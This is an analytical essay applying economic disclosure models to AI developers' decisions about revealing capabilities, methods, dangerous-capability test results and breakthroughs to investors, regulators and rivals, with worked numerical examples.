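When a company cares about its share price, it again matters that competitors as well as investors see its public statements. Darrough observes that if news of a low cost both pleases investors and discourages competitors, the company gains twice by publishing it. The company faces a conflict when news that raises the share price also provokes competitors.

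Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) studied an innovator that needs outside money for its research. It can persuade investors that its technology is good only by revealing technical knowledge that its competitors can use. The innovator therefore reveals part of what it knows. Investors find this convincing because it helps the innovator's competitors, and they judge the rest of its knowledge by how much it revealed.

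Darrough and Stoughton (1990) replaced the research rival with a company deciding whether to enter the market. In a hypothetical example of their result, a developer knows whether the market for a new AI product is large or small. The two are equally likely, and the developer cares only about its current share price.

| | Value if the rival stays out | Value if the rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | 10 | 6 |
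| Small market | 4 | 2 |

Suppose entry is expensive, and the rival will enter only if it thinks the chance of a large market is above 60%. If the developer stays silent whether the market is large or small, the rival puts the chance at 50% and stays out, and investors pay 7 for the developer's shares, the average of 10 and 4. A developer with a large market stays silent because proving it would bring the rival in and lower the share price to 6. A developer with a small market also stays silent, because its shares then sell for 7 instead of 4.

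If entry becomes cheaper, so that the rival needs only a 40% chance of a large market to enter, silence no longer keeps it out. Investors pay 4 for a silent developer, the average of 6 and 2, so a developer with a large market does better to prove it and be worth 6. Silence then implies a small market, and investors and the rival learn the market's size either way. Smith summarises the general result in the same way, saying that a developer might as well please its investors if the competitor will probably enter anyway, but can still stay silent if the competitor's decision depends on the news.

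The main competitors in AI entered the market long ago. If they are already using all the money and computing power they can get, news of a stronger model won't make them spend more, so a developer loses little by telling investors about it. The developer loses more if competitors are holding back, or if they can learn from the news where to spend.

Wagenhofer (1990) models an opponent who becomes more likely to take a harmful action as the news gets better. Suppose again that capabilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rival will start a crash programme if it believes the developer's capability is above 0.82. The programme would reduce the developer's value by 0.6. In one equilibrium, only developers between 0.42 and 0.82 disclose. Weaker developers stay silent to hide their weakness, and stronger ones do so to avoid provoking the rival. The average capability across both silent groups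 is 0.42, so investors value each silent developer at 0.42 and the rival does not start the programme. Even the best developer accepts this undervaluation, because disclosing would leave it with only 0.4.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium with the same numbers. If investors assume that any silent developer is at 0, the best developer gets 0.4 by disclosing and 0 by staying silent, so it discloses even if that provokes a rival. Matsuno notes that Wagenhofer's model always has a full-disclosure equilibrium, and so doubts that the model can explain proprietary costs. The outcome we should expect depends on how the audience usually interprets silence. Participants in the laboratory experiment by Jin and colleagues were not very suspicious of silence, which would make it easier for a leading developer to hide among weaker ones.

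### Scores, possibilities and methods

In practice, a developer can reveal some parts of a secret and keep others, though so far we have assumed that it reveals or keeps the whole secret. Some parts are more useful to competitors than others.

An AI developer can disclose how capable its model is, for example by publishing its score on a programming test. Investors can use the score to estimate what the model is worth, and competitors can use it to see how far behind they are, but not to learn how to catch up. The developer can also disclose that an approach works, or that a model can do something nobody was sure a model could do. Competitors can then stop exploring dead ends and put their researchers on the right problem. Or it can disclose the method itself, including the training data, the model's design and how it was trained. A competitor with enough computing power could use these to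 build something similar.

Verrecchia's threshold shows why a developer would publish its score but not its method. Suppose investors initially think the developer is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1, and publishing a score costs 0.05. Only the least valuable 10% of developers then withhold their scores. Suppose also that after seeing a score, investors are still unsure of the developer's value within a range of 0.1. Publishing the method would remove that uncertainty, but it would raise investors' estimate by at most 0.05. If competitors could use the method to reduce the developer's value by 0.2, no developer publishes it. Investors don't treat this silence as a bad sign, because developers with excellent methods are silent too.

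Companies in other industries make similar choices about what to disclose. Smith cites research on technologies that American companies keep as trade secrets. Securities rules require these companies to disclose that such technologies exist, but not the specifics. He also cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who studied managers' calls with investors. Managers sometimes refuse to answer questions that ask for amounts of money, locations or times, which the researchers attribute to a fear of revealing proprietary information. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptography was similarly selective.

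Information about a model's performance level cannot always be separated from information about what is possible. When a model scores high on a test that everyone expected AI to fail, competitors also learn that such a score is possible. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart gave only levels, but a competitor whose own progress had stalled would have learned from it that further improvement was achievable. A developer must also be able to prove the level without revealing the method. It can do this with a mathematical proof produced by the model, but not with a score that outsiders cannot reproduce.

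### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, disclosed the model's performance but explicitly withheld the methods used to build it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had given the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training data. The GPT-4 report included many exam results, such as a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. But it gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

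OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details, the competitive landscape and safety implications. The first is a proprietary cost in Verrecchia's sense, while the second is a different kind of cost because it falls partly on people outside the company. OpenAI did not say which details it withheld for which reason, so readers could not tell how much it would have published if it had had no competitors. It said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. Disclosing details only to chosen advisers avoids most of the proprietary cost, but it does not help the public estimate what was withheld.

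Developers' disclosure of their methods has changed little. Developers of closed models still publish test scores but withhold their training methods. Those that publicly release a model's weights inevitably reveal its size and architecture, but they can still withhold the training data. Disclosure of measurements has changed more, as OpenAI's log-perplexity chart shows. OpenAI went further when it said that AI had helped design its latest models, which revealed that this was possible but not how it was done.

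## Doubt about whether a developer has anything to disclose

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985) wrote *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company later earns. Verrecchia's proprietary cost can't explain this. In Dye's model, managers can withhold bad news because investors aren't sure the managers have any news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

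### How bad news hides behind ignorance

Let $p$ be the probability that a developer is informed, meaning it knows its type and can prove it. Economists call this its information endowment. With probability $1-p$, it knows no more than the audience. An uninformed developer has to stay silent because it can't prove it has no test result to show.

Suppose again that capability lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that disclosure is free. Informed developers above a threshold $s$ disclose. The silent group then contains all the uninformed developers, whose average capability is 1/2, and the informed ones below $s$, whose average is $s/2$. Weighting the two averages by the size of each group gives

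$$E[t \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + ps\cdot\frac{s}{2}}{(1-p)+ps}.$$

A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so this estimate must equal $s$. Multiplying out gives $ps^2 + 2(1-p)s - (1-p) = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}.$$

The figures below illustrate the formula.

| Chance that a developer is informed | Threshold, and estimate of a silent developer | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
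|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of developers are informed, one with a capability of 0.3 stays silent, and the audience estimates its capability at 0.41. As the share of informed developers $p$ rises, fewer of them can hide their results, and the audience has more reason to suspect that a silent developer is withholding one. But even when the audience is 99% sure that a developer is informed, the weakest 9% of informed developers stay silent.

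For any distribution with lowest type $a$ and average $\mu$, Smith derives a condition that we can write as

$$(1-p)(\mu - s) = p\int_a^s F(t)\,dt.$$

As $s$ rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so they are equal at only one value of $s$, which is below $\mu$. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and an informed developer with above-average news always discloses it. In Verrecchia's model, by contrast, no one discloses if the cost of disclosure is high enough.

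The equilibrium threshold also makes the audience as sceptical as it can consistently be, because it gives the lowest possible estimate of a developer's value after silence. With $p$ at 0.5, a silent developer would be worth 0.43 on average at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.425 at a threshold of 0.6, compared with 0.414 at the equilibrium threshold. Smith credits this result to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011).

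Smith also shows that if types follow a normal distribution, the share of developers that disclose depends only on $p$. If everyone learns that the whole industry has advanced by a year, the audience expects more of silent developers too, so the share that disclose does not change. In this model, a developer known for strong research is no more likely to disclose than one with a weaker reputation.

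### What an AI developer might not know

Smith thinks the model fits drug companies well. Clinical trial results are verifiable, strongly affect the company's value, and arrive at a time that investors can't observe. He doubts that the model fits earnings forecasts, since a company almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings. AI developers can resemble either case, depending on what the audience wants to know.

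Outsiders often don't know whether a developer has a stronger model than its current product. A developer without one knows it has none, so it is the weakest type rather than an uninformed one. A developer still training its next model is more like Dye's uninformed manager, because nobody can yet say how good that model will be, and the fair estimate of its quality is the average. A developer whose finished model is disappointing can stay silent and pass for one that is still training.

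This excuse becomes less believable over time, because the longer outsiders have known that a training run is under way, the more likely they think it is that the developer has seen the result. If $p$ rises from 0.5 at one date to 0.9 at a later one, and we treat each date as a separate game, developers with results between 0.24 and 0.41 will disclose only at the later date. These late disclosures will be of mediocre results, because developers with better ones will have disclosed at the start. The model therefore predicts a delay beyond the deployment lag only for weak results.

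Outsiders may also know that a model exists but not whether its developer has measured a particular ability. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where the developer wants regulators' estimate to be low. With the same numbers, and 1 as the most dangerous, a developer stays silent when its tests put the danger above 0.59 if $p$ is 0.5, and above 0.76 if $p$ is 0.9. Developers therefore withhold results for the most dangerous models, even though disclosure is free and they have no rivals to fear.

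How easily a developer can pass for uninformed depends on the ability. Leading developers publish results of tests for some dangers, so a developer that stopped reporting one of them would have trouble claiming it had no result. For an ability that outsiders have never thought to ask about, $p$ may be very low. Smith mentions another reading of the model that extends the excuse to managers who are informed but can't credibly convey what they know. Researchers who use an AI model every day may be fairly sure it can do something dangerous but have no test result that would convince anyone else.

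### Hiding the extremes or the middle

Dye's managers all want the highest possible estimate. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) allows for other aims. The audience is unsure about the facts and about whether the sender knows them. The sender's statements may be vague but must be true, so an uninformed sender can be sure of telling the truth only by saying nothing.

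They find that full disclosure is almost never an equilibrium once the audience has this doubt. Unraveling depends on the audience treating every silent developer as the worst type, which it can't do when some silent developers are uninformed.

Which results the developer hides depends on whether its preferred estimate rises by more or less than half a unit for each unit increase in its true capability, $t$. Suppose the audience believes $t$ if the developer discloses and $n$ if it is silent. The developer will choose silence if its preferred estimate is on the $n$ side of the halfway point between $n$ and $t$, and that point rises by half a unit when $t$ rises by one.

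A developer that wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth, hides bad news, as in Dye's model. If its preferred estimate rises slowly with the truth and matches it somewhere in the middle of the range, the developer can hide both extremes. An AI developer might have preferences like these if it wants investors to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is manageable. Its silence could then mean that the model is very strong or very weak, or that the developer has no results yet.

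The weakest and strongest types could also stay silent together in Wagenhofer's model, but full disclosure was possible there too, and here it almost never is. It is still hard to predict how much the developer will disclose. In one of Hummel and colleagues' examples, the true value can be anywhere between −50 and 50, and the sender is informed half the time. In one equilibrium an informed sender discloses values between about −2.6 and 29.5, and in another only those between about −0.05 and 4.2. The sender has the same aims in both, but the audience interprets silence differently.

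The pattern changes when the estimate a developer wants the audience to hold rises almost as fast as its true capability. For example, a developer might always want to look 0.1 more capable than it is, perhaps because customers would soon notice a bigger exaggeration. If half of developers are informed, the audience's estimate of a silent developer in this invented case is 0.48, and informed developers between 0.28 and 0.48 stay silent. An informed developer at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, so it discloses, because 0.2 is closer to 0.3 than 0.48 is.

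Hummel and colleagues think this fits company behaviour better than Dye's assumption does. They cite Skinner (1994), who found that companies volunteer extremely bad news more often than moderately bad news. Kasznik and Lev (1995) found that companies facing larger earnings disappointments were more likely to warn investors. AI developers may likewise volunteer very bad news about models they are about to sell, since customers will soon find out anyway. They have less reason to do so for models they keep internal.

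### When each developer doubts what the other knows

Hummel and colleagues' model has a single sender, so it applies directly if a rival only listens and reacts. But AI developers listen to each other while holding secrets of their own. Hummel and colleagues see "no direct parallel" between their results and earlier work on several informed experts, by Shin (1994) and by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), in which each expert wants one particular outcome whatever the facts are.

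Part of the argument should still hold with a second developer. As long as outsiders think a developer may be uninformed, they can't assume the worst from its silence. The one-sender model doesn't cover how one developer's disclosure changes what outsiders think the other knows.

*Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks followed Citibank in reporting default levels on their loans to the Third World. The banks were trying to influence the financial market's view of their value. A change in $p$, the probability outsiders assign to a developer having a result, could produce this sort of chain. Suppose one AI developer publishes the results of a new test, and outsiders conclude that its rival has probably run the test too. If that raises $p$ for the rival from 0.5 to 0.9, a rival with a result of 0.3 will now disclose it, although it has learned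 nothing new.

A developer's uncertainty about its rival also affects how much it expects to lose by disclosing. If the rival has already made the same discovery, it may learn little from the news. In Verrecchia's example the threshold was twice the cost of disclosure. Suppose the cost is 0.2 but arises only if the rival doesn't already know, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that the rival knows. The expected cost is then 0.1, and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A developer that believes only it has made a discovery should therefore be more secretive than one that suspects its rivals have made it too, provided that the rivals would use the news against it.

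### Deciding not to measure

In the analysis so far, chance determines whether a developer is informed. In practice, developers decide which tests to run, and they might choose to stay ignorant if ignorance is a good excuse for silence.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will decline to test its product only if the law requires it to disclose the results. They call this paradoxical.

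The capability example shows why. Suppose nobody is obliged to disclose and outsiders believe that developers don't test, so a silent developer is worth 0.5. A developer that secretly runs a test can publish a result above 0.5 and withhold one below it. Half the time it publishes and is worth 0.75 on average, and otherwise it stays silent and is worth 0.5, for an overall average of 0.625. The test is worth 0.125 to the developer because it doesn't have to reveal a bad result. The more outsiders expect developers to test, the less they value silent ones and the more the test is worth, up to 0.5 when they expect every developer to test.

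If testing is free or cheap, every developer tests, $p$ rises to 1 and unraveling starts again. If a test costs between 0.125 and 0.5, there can be one equilibrium in which everyone tests and another in which nobody does. With a cost of 0.3, developers average 0.2 each if they all test and 0.5 if none do, but when everyone else is testing, any developer that stopped would look like the worst.

Now suppose the law makes developers publish whatever they find, and outsiders trust it to work. Outsiders then infer that a silent developer has not tested, and they value it at 0.5. Testing would also give the developer 0.5 on average, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

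Companies usually gain something from testing even if they must disclose the results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can set a better price if they know how risky their product is, but that differ in what it costs them to find out. More of them test when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about a bad result. Consumers then hear good news more often but never hear the worst. Under a duty to disclose, consumers learn every result, but fewer companies test, so either rule can be better for society.

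Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent if companies must compensate consumers for all harm, because consumers then no longer need to know the risk. The trade-off remains if companies are liable only when they have been careless.

A government that could see and control how much companies investigate would also want full disclosure, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to exercise that control. They note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Rules on AI testing are likely to have similar gaps. California's SB 53 sets no minimum content for its reports, which leaves developers considerable freedom not to investigate. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability by disclosing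 whatever it learns or by learning nothing.

Developers can also choose how informative a test is. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies a seller that begins uninformed and decides both what evidence to produce and whether to show it. It concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. An AI developer in this position would rather announce that its model had passed a safety test than publish the margin by which it passed.

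### The developer's own need to know

A developer can use test results for purposes other than publication. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is being sold. A benchmark score that customers could soon work out for themselves is foreknowledge. A test that exposes a fault early enough to fix lets the developer make the model more valuable.

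Shavell finds that voluntary disclosure gives companies too much incentive to acquire information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. Later work qualifies both conclusions. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer optimal if owners already know more than outsiders before investigating. AI developers are usually in this position because they have watched their models being built. According to *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, sellers without all the bargaining power may investigate too little even when disclosure is voluntary.

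A developer probably knows its model's general capability, because it has to measure that capability to tell whether an expensive training run is working and what to charge for the model. Outsiders should therefore put $p$, the probability that the developer has this information, close to 1 and give little weight to a claim of ignorance.

Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to skip, because a developer can sell a programming assistant without knowing whether it would help someone make a weapon. The developer may also want to skip them, since a bad result could oblige it to take expensive precautions under a safety policy. But if its staff use the model inside the company, skipping the tests raises the developer's own risk of accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer that worries about such accidents has a reason to test. Outside evaluators can make ignorance a less plausible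 excuse by confirming which tests a developer has run.

### Leaks

A developer's employees may leak information that it chooses not to disclose. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, add leaks to the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon. If an informed company says nothing, a leak occurs with probability $\ell$. With probability $q$, the leak reveals exactly what the company knows. Otherwise it reveals only that the company is withholding information.

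With capability between 0 and 1, the developer at the threshold is indifferent when

$$s = \ell\left[qs + (1-q)\frac{s}{2}\right] + (1-\ell)P,$$

where $P$ is the audience's estimate of a developer when it has heard nothing from anyone. A leak that reveals everything leaves this developer with its true value, $s$, which is what it would have had by disclosing. A leak that reveals only its secrecy is worse, because outsiders then know that it lies somewhere below the threshold and value it at $s/2$. Fear of being caught this way encourages disclosure.

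The possibility of leaks also raises $P$. If secrets often get out, a developer that has had no leaks is more likely to have no secret. Ebert and colleagues call this the concealment effect because it rewards developers that hide their results. It works against the fear of exposure, so more leaks can either increase or reduce disclosure.

Suppose $p$ is 0.8. Without leaks, the threshold is 0.31. If half of all secrets leak and every leak reveals the capability, we calculate from the formula that the threshold rises to 0.37, so developers disclose less. If the leaks reveal only that the developer has a secret, the threshold falls to 0.25. Ebert and colleagues work out an intermediate case in which nine in ten leaks reveal the capability. As the chance of a leak increases, the threshold rises to a peak of 0.36 at 72%, then falls.

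Less voluntary disclosure doesn't necessarily leave the public worse informed. When nothing leaks, 31% of informed developers stay silent, and their results stay hidden. When half of all secrets leak in full, 37% stay silent, but only about 18% of informed developers keep their results hidden.

Whether a developer discloses before a leak also depends on its time horizon. If a leak reveals only that a developer is withholding something, the developer can still publish the facts. Outsiders then know that it is informed, so the original unraveling argument applies and every developer in this position discloses. A developer that cares mainly about its long-run reputation can therefore wait to see whether anything leaks, while one that cares about this week's share price has more reason to disclose first.

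Ebert and colleagues give the example of the iPhone 12. In early 2020, leaks suggested that production was running late, and with no statement from Apple, people speculated about a delay of several months. In July, the company's finance chief announced that the delay would be a few weeks. Jung and Kwon had pointed out that this kind of timing can show that managers were withholding news, because they reveal that it isn't as bad as investors fear only after investors have learned of it independently.

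Employees who leaked to Axios mostly revealed that developers were keeping something secret, although they also gave readers some idea of the danger by describing models that were hard to contain. The theory predicts that a developer will publish more after such a leak, especially if the truth is less alarming than what outsiders now imagine. Anthropic and OpenAI did issue their joint statement on cryptography in December, but we don't know whether the leak influenced them.

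Ebert and colleagues treat leaks as accidents, but these employees chose what to tell a reporter and may have picked the most worrying parts. Their model also covers only one secret, while a leak about an AI developer changes how outsiders interpret its later silence. Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer expect anyone to believe they might have nothing stronger than their products, but they can still leave outsiders unsure which abilities they have measured.

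## Disclosing progress to a rival in a research race

In the models of market competition, a rival responds to news by changing its prices or output, or by deciding whether to enter. But AI developers are also racing to build their next models, so a rival may hear of a breakthrough while it is still deciding what to research and how much to spend. It may quit because it no longer expects to win, copy what it has learned, or hurry because it now knows the race is close. A leader gains from disclosure if the rival quits and usually loses if the rival copies or hurries. Most models of research races leave out investors and customers, so the leader's only reason to disclose is to influence its rival.

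### Driving a rival out

Companies often announce products long before they can sell them. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) cites a study of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after the announcement, and 22% at least a year after. Such announcements may be aimed at competitors. Boeing named its planned 7E7 airliner in January 2003, five years before it was due to enter service, and said in its press release that the name "signals the company's commitment" to the project.

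In Gill's model, two companies develop competing innovations in two stages. Research gives each company an intermediate result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The leader gets its result, $x_a$, first. It then decides whether to publish the result, at a tiny cost, and whether to pay $c$ to develop its innovation. The follower sees what the leader publishes but not whether the leader is going ahead with development. The follower then gets its own result, $x_b$, and decides whether to pay $c$ to develop its own innovation.

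If the leader has published, the follower can use what it reads to improve its own result to

$$\max\{x_b,\; x_b + s(x_a - x_b)\}.$$

The spillover $s$ is the share of the leader's advantage that the follower gains. A follower that was already ahead learns nothing useful. One that was behind can only partly catch up, because $s$ is less than 1.

The value of a finished innovation is equally likely to be anywhere between the company's intermediate result and 1, so on average it is $(1+x)/2$. A company that is alone in the market keeps all of this value. If both finish, each keeps only a fraction $\alpha$ of its own, and a lower $\alpha$ means fiercer competition. A company that is sure its rival is going ahead will therefore continue only if $\alpha(1+x)/2$ covers the development cost, which means

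$$x \ge \frac{2c}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A company that is sure its rival has quit needs only $2c - 1$.

Publication can discourage the follower even though it also helps the follower's research. A leader about to abandon the project would not accept even a tiny loss to publish, so publication proves that the leader is going ahead. The follower then needs a better result of its own to continue.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.45. A follower that thinks the leader has quit will continue whatever its result, but one that knows the leader is investing needs a result of at least 0.5 to continue. Now suppose the leader publishes a result of 0.8 when the follower has 0.4.

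| Spillover | Follower's improved result | Follower's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | quits |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | stays |

The leader has to decide what to do before it knows the follower's result. If the spillover is 0.2, Gill's formulas imply that the leader abandons the project when its own result is below 0.125 and publishes any better result. If the spillover is 0.8, it publishes only results between 0.125 and about 0.55. At that spillover, a leader with a result of 0.6 does better to stay silent. If it published, the follower would quit only with a result below 0.1, because the published result would help it so much. If it says nothing, the follower can't tell whether the leader has given up or is hiding an excellent result, and quits with any result below about 0.31.

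Unlike in Verrecchia's model, the strongest companies may stay silent here, because a better result gives the follower more to copy.

This pattern appears in only one of the four cases that Gill distinguishes.

| Costs and competition | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| (a) Low costs, competition not too strong ($2c \le \alpha$) | Always goes ahead and never publishes |
| (b) Middling costs, weak competition ($\alpha/2 < c < \alpha$, $\alpha > 1/2$) | Abandons poor results and publishes middling ones. Keeps very good ones secret unless spillovers are low |
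| (c) Middling costs, strong competition ($\alpha/2 < c \le 1/2$, $\alpha \le 1/2$) | Always goes ahead and never publishes |
| (d) High costs ($c \ge \alpha$, $c > 1/2$) | Abandons poor results and publishes all the others. If competition is strong, it may instead publish nothing |

The leader stays silent in cases (a) and (c) for opposite reasons. In case (a), the follower will continue whatever it hears, so publishing could only help the follower. In case (c), the follower already assumes that the leader is going ahead, and competition is strong enough that this assumption alone drives out many followers, sometimes all of them. In case (d), costs are so high that any follower that knows the leader is investing will quit, however much it learns.

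Case (a) probably best fits the race among the largest AI developers. Each seems ready to keep training new models even if it is sure the others will too, and Gill's model then predicts no disclosure aimed at deterring rivals. A small developer deciding whether to pay for a very large training run is more like the follower in case (b) or (d), and news of a rival's progress might persuade it to quit.

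Spillovers are also likely to be large in AI. Gill says they depend on how close the companies' lines of research are, how well patents or copyright protect what the leader publishes, and how much detail it must reveal to be believed. The leading developers build similar models, so one could readily use another's methods. Publishing only a test score would limit the spillover, if rivals believed it.

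A leader sometimes wants its rival to stay in the race. Gill cites De Fraja (1993), who found that a company may disclose knowledge to encourage its rival's research if the loser of the race also benefits from the winner's innovation. For example, an AI developer might publish a technique for making models safer because it would benefit if a competitor improved on the technique.

### When the news makes a rival hurry

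*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race in which disclosing a breakthrough doesn't help a rival copy it. Two companies each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each chooses at every moment how hard to work. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely but costs more. The companies can't see each other's progress, but one that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without revealing how it did so. Kocourek's examples include SpaceX's launches, which show what its rockets can do but not how they work.

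The effect of this news depends on the rival's own progress. A rival still looking for its first breakthrough becomes discouraged and works less, while one that already has its first breakthrough learns that the race is close and works harder. The effect is easiest to calculate for a race in which both companies can see each other's progress. The following figures come from solving Kocourek's equations for an invented case with a research difficulty (defined below) of 0.1.

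| Company's own position | Effort if its rival has no breakthrough | Effort if its rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough yet | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

A company gains by revealing its breakthrough only if the rival is behind and likely to stay there. Once one company has revealed a breakthrough, the other never does, because that would only show the first company that the two are level and lead it to work harder. Unlike the banks that followed Citibank, companies in this model have no investors to impress.

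The first company's decision depends on the difficulty of the research, which Kocourek measures as the cost of effort times the companies' impatience, divided by the value of the patent. Solving the model numerically, he finds that companies never reveal a breakthrough if difficulty is below about 0.111, because the rival will probably catch up soon, and reveal it at once if difficulty is above about 0.171. Between these values, each company would like the other to reveal first, so it reveals its own breakthrough only some of the time or after a delay. If neither has revealed anything by a certain date, neither ever will, because each thinks it too likely that the other has also succeeded.

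By this measure, a more valuable prize makes research less difficult, because it justifies more effort. Companies racing for an enormous prize should therefore be secretive, unless their costs are equally large. Secrecy is also likely if Amodei is right that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, because a rival that hears of a breakthrough may already have made it or be about to make it.

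Kocourek finds that the companies' expected profits are never lower when they can choose whether to reveal breakthroughs than when they must reveal them or have no way to do so. His comparison counts only the companies' profits, so it doesn't show whether the public is also better off when companies choose.

### Hiding a shortcut

A rival can also respond to bad news by switching methods. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two companies racing to develop a product, with a fixed prize for the first to finish. Each can use an existing method or look for a new one that would let it finish sooner. The paper's example is the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, in which some companies used viral vectors, an established technology, while others worked on messenger RNA, which took longer to master but made development faster. An AI developer may similarly have to choose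 between putting more computing power into a familiar training method and looking for a better one.

Suppose finishing the product with the old method takes 18 months on average. Finding the new method takes an average of 8 months, and finishing the product with it takes another 4. These figures are invented, but they fall in the range where Kim and Poggi find that a company can benefit from concealing its progress. While neither company has the new method, both should look for it, since finding it and finishing the product takes 12 months on average, less than the 18 with the old method.

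Now company A finds the new method. If B keeps looking for it, B has a 16.7% chance of winning, because it must find the method before A finishes and then finish before A does. If B switches to the old method, its chance is 18.2%. B would therefore like to know that A has the new method, because it could then stop looking and switch. If A hides its discovery, B keeps searching.

But A could also patent the method and license it to B. B would accept any fee that left it no worse off than using the old method, so A can keep about 82% of the prize. If A instead hides the method, B might find and patent it. A's right to keep using it would then depend on the prior-use defence, a legal rule that lets a company continue using a method it discovered independently before someone else patented it.

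| A's choice | A's expected share of the prize |
|---|---|
| Hide the method, with a prior-use defence that always succeeds | 83% |
| Patent the method and license it to B | 82% |
| Hide the method, with no prior-use defence | 73% |

So A hides the method only if the defence is strong. Even then, licensing shortens the race, which saves both companies money, and A can take part of B's saving through the fee. This benefit matters less when the prize is large. If the defence always succeeds, the formulas in Kim and Poggi imply that A prefers to hide the method once the prize exceeds about 172 times each company's monthly spending. More generally, they find that both companies hide their discoveries when the prize is large enough and the defence strong enough. Under intermediate conditions, neither always patenting nor always keeping discoveries secret is stable, and companies patent only some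 of the time.

Secrecy makes innovation slower. In the example, the companies finish the product in six months on average if they share the new method as soon as one of them finds it, and in about 7.3 months if both hide it.

Kim and Poggi do not discuss AI, but AI developers keep their training methods secret, which suggests that they rarely license them to one another. If so, Kim and Poggi's closest case is the one where nobody can patent the new method and each company has to find it independently. A developer then runs little risk of losing the right to use a training method by hiding it, and would earn no licence fee by revealing it. In our example, A wins 83.3% of the time if B doesn't know about its discovery and 81.8% if B does. A therefore still hides it, though the difference is so small that the effect of an announcement on investors could easily matter more. The case for secrecy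 would be stronger if knowing that the method exists also helped B to find it.

The news may also make no difference, because concealment misleads a rival only when the rival's best choice depends on what the leader has found. If the new method is easy enough to find, B does best to keep looking even when it knows that A has succeeded. If the method is hard enough to find, neither company looks for it.

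### Waiting until the result is better

A company that has made a breakthrough may want to improve it before disclosing anything. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) study this choice in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*. In their model, a company makes a breakthrough in secret, and the value of its innovation keeps growing, though more and more slowly. The company can patent at any time, which ends the race and reveals its technology to possible competitors. If it waits, another company may patent first.

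They find that companies may disclose either earlier or later than would be best for society. Fear of being beaten makes them disclose too early, before they have developed the innovation properly, and this fear grows with the number of competitors. Companies may disclose too late because others will build on what they reveal, and a company that may not take part in the next race doesn't count all the benefits of that later work. Two companies working secretly on the same problem also duplicate each other's spending, but each ignores the other's share of the cost when deciding whether to keep waiting.

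Hopenhayn and Squintani calibrated their model to statistics on the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. Fear of being beaten appeared to dominate. The best research period for society would have been 43% longer than the one in the model, and the seeds breeders patented were worth only 62% as much to society as the ideal ones. Weakening patents enough to reduce competing breeders from four to two would have raised welfare by 46%. Almost all of this gain came from having fewer competitors, because weaker patents with the same number of breeders would have raised welfare by only 5%.

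In the full version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, companies that are certain to take part in every later race never disclose too late. This would seem to predict hasty disclosure by the leading AI developers, who expect to keep competing, but a company in the model gains exclusive rights when it discloses. An AI developer that announces a capability gains at most some attention and perhaps some customers, and can't stop a competitor from developing the same capability. Its fear of being beaten is more likely to make it release a product early than to publish a training method.

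Companies that share results for a fee may be more willing to share at some stages of a project than at others. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2007) models a race in which each company knows how far the other has got, and the leader can sell its results to its competitor. If the competitor will never drop out, the companies become less willing to share as the project nears completion. Sharing a result early has little effect on who finishes first because much is still uncertain, but sharing one near the end may deprive the leader of a period of monopoly. If the competitor might drop out, the companies can instead become more willing to share over time, since the leader's best chance of driving the competitor out may come early.

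OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3, which resembles a company sharing less as it approaches something valuable. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper openly rather than selling it to a competitor, and competition was only one of its stated reasons for disclosing less about GPT-4.

### What companies announce about their patents

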